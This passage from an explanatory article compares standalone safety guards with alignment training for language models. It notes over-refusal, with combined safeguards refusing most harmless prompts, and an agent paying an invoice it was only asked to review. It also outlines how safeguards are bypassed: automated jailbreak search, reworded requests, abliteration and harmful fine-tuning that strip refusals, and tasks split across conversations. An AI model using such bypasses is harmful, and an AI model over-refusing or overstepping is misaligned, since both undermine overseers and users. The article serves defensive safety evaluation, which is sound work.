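| 4.3% | 2,150 | 215 | 18 hours | $262,000 |

The last row uses the smaller HaloGuard 1.0's false-positive rate on English benchmarks. Benchmark prompts are harder than ordinary conversation, so the team would probably see fewer false positives. But HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless responses in its own English tests, and a team that used both guards at their published thresholds could get a lot of complaints. It should first run them on its own traffic without blocking anything, count the false positives, and raise the thresholds if necessary.

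HaloGuard 1.0 also outputs a category and a confidence score with each verdict. The team could automatically block content flagged for weapons with high confidence, and only log content flagged for legal advice with low confidence, which would reduce the number of appeals.

Finally, the team has to keep the guard up to date, because a new main model may write differently, users will bring new topics, and attackers will share new jailbreaks. If this takes two working days a month, it costs $19,200 a year. With released guards, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and one round of professional red teaming, the first year would cost about $49,000, including $8,500 for hosting. If the team fine-tuned its own guard instead, it would pay about $21,000 more, almost all for staff time.

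## What does alignment training do that a guard cannot?

Alignment training affects everything the main model writes and does, while a guard can only block or divert particular requests and responses. Guards have stopped far more jailbreaks than alignment training has, though. When Sharma and colleagues replayed prompts from their first bounty, alignment training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on a helpful-only model, and the guards stopped about 96% of the rest.

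The team had also tried training the main model on successful attacks, but in preliminary experiments the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from text to code.

### Limits of that comparison

The prompts came from people who were attacking an aligned model behind guards and had already worded their requests to avoid refusals. The test therefore measures what alignment training adds against prepared attackers. It provides little evidence about plain requests, which such training handles best.

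Many participants had also reworded the questions. One asked about extracting protein from bean mash instead of extracting the toxin ricin from castor beans, and a model that answers the milder question hasn't necessarily failed. The bounty covered only weapons topics, so the result may not apply to fraud or harassment.

Alignment training seemed to make a much bigger difference in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which tested an attack on two models with 7 billion weights, both built on Llama 2. A program searched for combinations of fluent sentences that would get the model to answer a harmful request. It succeeded on about 74 of 100 requests against Vicuna, which has weak safety training, and on about 15 of 100 against Llama 2 Chat, which refuses far more readily. The models differ in other ways, but safety training is probably the main reason for the gap.

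An 8-billion-parameter guard cut the attack success rate against Vicuna from 74% to 3%, so it was still the stronger defence. It did worse against attacks from a language model that rewrote its own prompts. Those succeeded 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search budget.

### Small models that correct themselves

A separate guard is easier to justify when the main model is small, because Constitutional AI requires a model to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and small models do this unevenly. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested this step on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed each model's refusals by abliteration, which suppresses a single direction in the model's activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

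The two Llama-based models improved the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to detect the harm, and some critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often detected the problem but only added warnings, leaving the harmful content in place.

Small size may not be the cause, because the test included no larger models and abliteration damaged some models more than others. After abliteration, Qwen2.5's score on judging whether an action is wrong fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. It still recognised many harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, which is encouraging for small guards because they have to recognise harm but not write a critique or a better answer.

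In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) went further and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own rewritten answers, then on 5,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's average score on a conversation test also fell by 9.8%. The model sometimes kept repeating its closing pleasantries, which Zhang traced to emojis in the rewritten answers.

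In a follow-up student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang used GPT-4o mini to clean the training data. Training then ran smoothly, but Zhang did not measure the new model's safety or helpfulness.

A developer may gain more by choosing a main model that someone else has aligned well. *GR-SAP* (2026) compared four open models on four sets of safety prompts. The average rate of harmful responses was 0.6% for OLMo 2, 3.7% for Llama 3, 12.4% for Qwen2.5 and 37.3% for Mistral, so a guard has far more to catch with Mistral than with OLMo 2.

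### When fine-tuning weakens the refusals

Developers often fine-tune an open model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier experiments that found this effect, which tended to be strongest for examples with lists, bullet points or mathematics. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts the mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal, which would explain why developers can restore the refusals afterwards.

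Small-scale safety training may be especially fragile. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with a Llama 3 model whose refusals had been removed and trained several versions of it to be safe again. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, one version's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. Meta's own safety-trained version scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The difference may come from the scale of Meta's training, or from damage done to the other versions when their refusals were removed.

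When later training has weakened a model's alignment, reminding the model of its principles recovers only part of what was lost. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on written constitutions and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for not refusing. It later tested them on harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, starting their reasoning with either a sentence about checking the constitution or a neutral sentence. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 comparisons. The model refused only with the constitutional opening in 524 of these and only with the neutral one in the other 153. This was a net gain of about 11 percentage points in refusals, which left most of the damage in place.

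A separate input guard avoids this problem because it doesn't use the main model. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard blocked 96% of the optimised attacks and 98% of plain harmful requests, whether it was protecting Vicuna or Llama 2 Chat. The tests compared two different models rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the output of a guard that reads only the prompt.

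A probe is less dependable here because it reads the main model's activations. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 49% of the optimised attacks on Llama 2 Chat and none of those on Vicuna, even though they trained it separately for each model. A developer who fine-tunes the main model should therefore retest its probes.

Even with a guard, the system becomes weaker when the main model stops refusing. Suppose a guard misses 4% of attacks, and the main model answers 15% of those that reach it. If the two fail independently, 0.6% of attacks succeed. If fine-tuning raises the 15% to 74% and the guard stays the same, about 3% succeed.

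Fine-tuning can weaken guards too. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines this risk by fine-tuning three guards on 2,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. A developer who adapts a guard to a new field should check that it still catches the harms it caught before.

One way to protect the main model is to mix safety examples into its fine-tuning data. GR-SAP has the model generate these examples itself and then revises any unsafe answers. Preparing them takes about 13 minutes on one H100, which costs about 64 cents at a rental price of $2.95 an hour.

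### What open weights allow

Alignment training changes the main model's own weights, so the model still refuses harmful requests when someone downloads it and runs it without a guard. This protects people who use the model as released, but someone who wants to remove the refusals can often do so cheaply.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reviews an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models on harmful examples using low-rank updates. The models had refused all unsafe instructions before fine-tuning, but refused only about 1% afterward. Abliteration can remove refusals just as effectively, and it lowered Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 68.3% to 68.1%.

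Therefore, neither alignment training nor a guard gives much protection against a determined person who has the weights. Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data should be harder to reverse, because the model never learns it. However, Sharma and colleagues point out that this approach is less flexible than a guard, whose policy a developer can change later.

### Harms that contain no forbidden text

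Alignment training can teach a model to give an honest opinion when a user asks about a weak business plan. If the model praised the plan instead, a policy-reading guard with a rule against flattery would have to work out that the plan was weak before it could apply the rule. Blocking the reply would also leave the user with no opinion.

Partial help also depends on the main model. A user who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may need a warning without a recipe. A guard can block the recipe, but the main model has to write the warning.

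*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the principles used in Constitutional AI can cover honesty and respect for people's autonomy as well as harmlessness, so a model can be trained for all of these qualities. The University of Oxford describes a study in which researchers trained models on material based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, after most of their pretraining but before they learned to act as assistants. These models did better than a control model on a few measures of alignment, including safety questions unlike those in training. This is modest evidence that training can change how a model behaves beyond the cases it has seen, but the study did not directly compare training with a guard.

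Alignment training can also teach a model unwanted behavior. One of Zhang's training prompts asked which bank robbers had been the most effective at getting away with it, a question that any popular history of crime might answer. Asked to choose the less harmful of two responses, GPT-4o picked a flat refusal over one that discussed the seriousness of the crime. A model trained on many such choices may learn to refuse harmless questions.

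Harm can also come from something the main model fails to do. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, in 580 scenarios. Among the stronger models, 52% to 57% of failures came from leaving out a required tool call. An agent might issue a refund without first checking the customer's identity. The refund looks ordinary, so a guard would have to know which step was missing to catch the mistake.

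### Harm spread over several actions

Most guards in commercial use check one tool call at a time, according to *AgentTrust* (2026). But whether an action is harmful can depend on what came before it. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice when the user only asked it to review the invoice. The payment names the right company and amount, so nothing in its text looks wrong.

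To test whether guards detect such problems, Jiao and Anderson used pairs of records from a benchmark introduced in *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The two records in a pair have the same messages and final action, and differ only in the description of the tool. Three guards did no better than chance at identifying the unsafe record, yet a simple calculation on their internal activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The activations therefore contained relevant information that the guards' verdicts did not reflect.

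They then trained probes on the activations of a general language model with 4 billion weights. The table gives average macro-F1 scores on six benchmarks. The probes in the last column were trained without data from the benchmark they were tested on.

| Guard | Probes trained on all six benchmarks | Tested benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion weights | 38.4 | 40.8 |
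| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG, a guard made for agents | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Refined probe | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The probes' large lead nearly disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks. So guards can learn to judge sequences of actions, but so far they have mostly learned the kinds they trained on.

Checking sequences also takes more computation. AgentTrust puts a typical programming session with Claude Code at over 100,000 tokens. If a session grows by 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, a guard that rereads everything at every step processes about 5 million tokens. Storing earlier calculations can avoid much of this repeated work, but guards that reason at length still add delay. *ToolSafe* (2026) argues that two such guards are too slow to check every tool call.

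Alignment training hasn't solved this problem either. *Unsafer in Many Turns* found that agents became substantially less safe when an attacker spread a harmful task over several turns. An aligned agent does have the advantage of choosing the actions, so it can ask the user before it pays the invoice. But if an attacker splits a task into innocent requests in separate conversations, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1, neither the agent nor an ordinary guard sees the whole plan.

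### When layers protect better together

Developers don't have to choose between the two methods. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends using its guard alongside alignment, limits on which tools a model can use, and human review. The benefit of adding a layer depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the others. If a guard misses a share p₁ of attacks and the main model answers a share p₂, the share that gets past both is

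P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails on 10% of attacks, both fail on 1% when their failures are independent, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend this to ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and still one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared, but they did not include guards.

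Alotaibi and Ahmed's data can be used for a small test of whether a guard and a main model tend to fail on the same prompts. They ran 800 attack prompts through Vicuna with and without the guard. Vicuna alone gave harmful answers to 73.5% of them. The guard let 14 prompts through, and Vicuna gave harmful answers to 11 of those, or 79%. The two rates are close, as they would be if the failures were independent. But with only 14 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 95%. They also report a correlation of 0.071 between attack success with and without the guard, but that figure follows from how few prompts the guard let through, so it can't establish whether the failures are independent.

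Better evidence on shared failures comes from tests of safeguards for agents. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) used 560 actions that a safeguard should block to test a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language-model judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
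| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

where P is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge are worth about 2.1. A guard and a main model are both language models, so they may behave more like the two judges, especially if they come from the same family. However, some of the overlap may arise because certain actions are hard for any judge to classify. Yang's test also had no attacker who adapted, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

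Adding safeguards also blocks more harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the guard with six other safeguards, including two probes and a system prompt that encourages refusals. The refusal rates below are for 100 harmless prompts on topics similar to those of the harmful prompts.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 74% | 8% |
| With the guard | 3% | 26% |
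| With the six other safeguards | 57% | 82% |
| With all seven | 2% | 83% |

With the guard in place, the six extra safeguards barely changed attack success but more than tripled refusals. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the full system refused 398. The combined system also refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that no safeguard refused by itself, because some safeguards changed the text or activations that others were checking.

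Testing each layer separately also underestimated how many attacks would succeed. For the six safeguards without the guard, it predicted 47%, but the actual figure was 57%. An attacker may also be able to break the layers one after another, as McKenzie and colleagues did in a study that Alotaibi and Ahmed cite. A developer who adds a guard to an aligned model should therefore test attacks on the two together, and count how many more harmless requests the combined system refuses.
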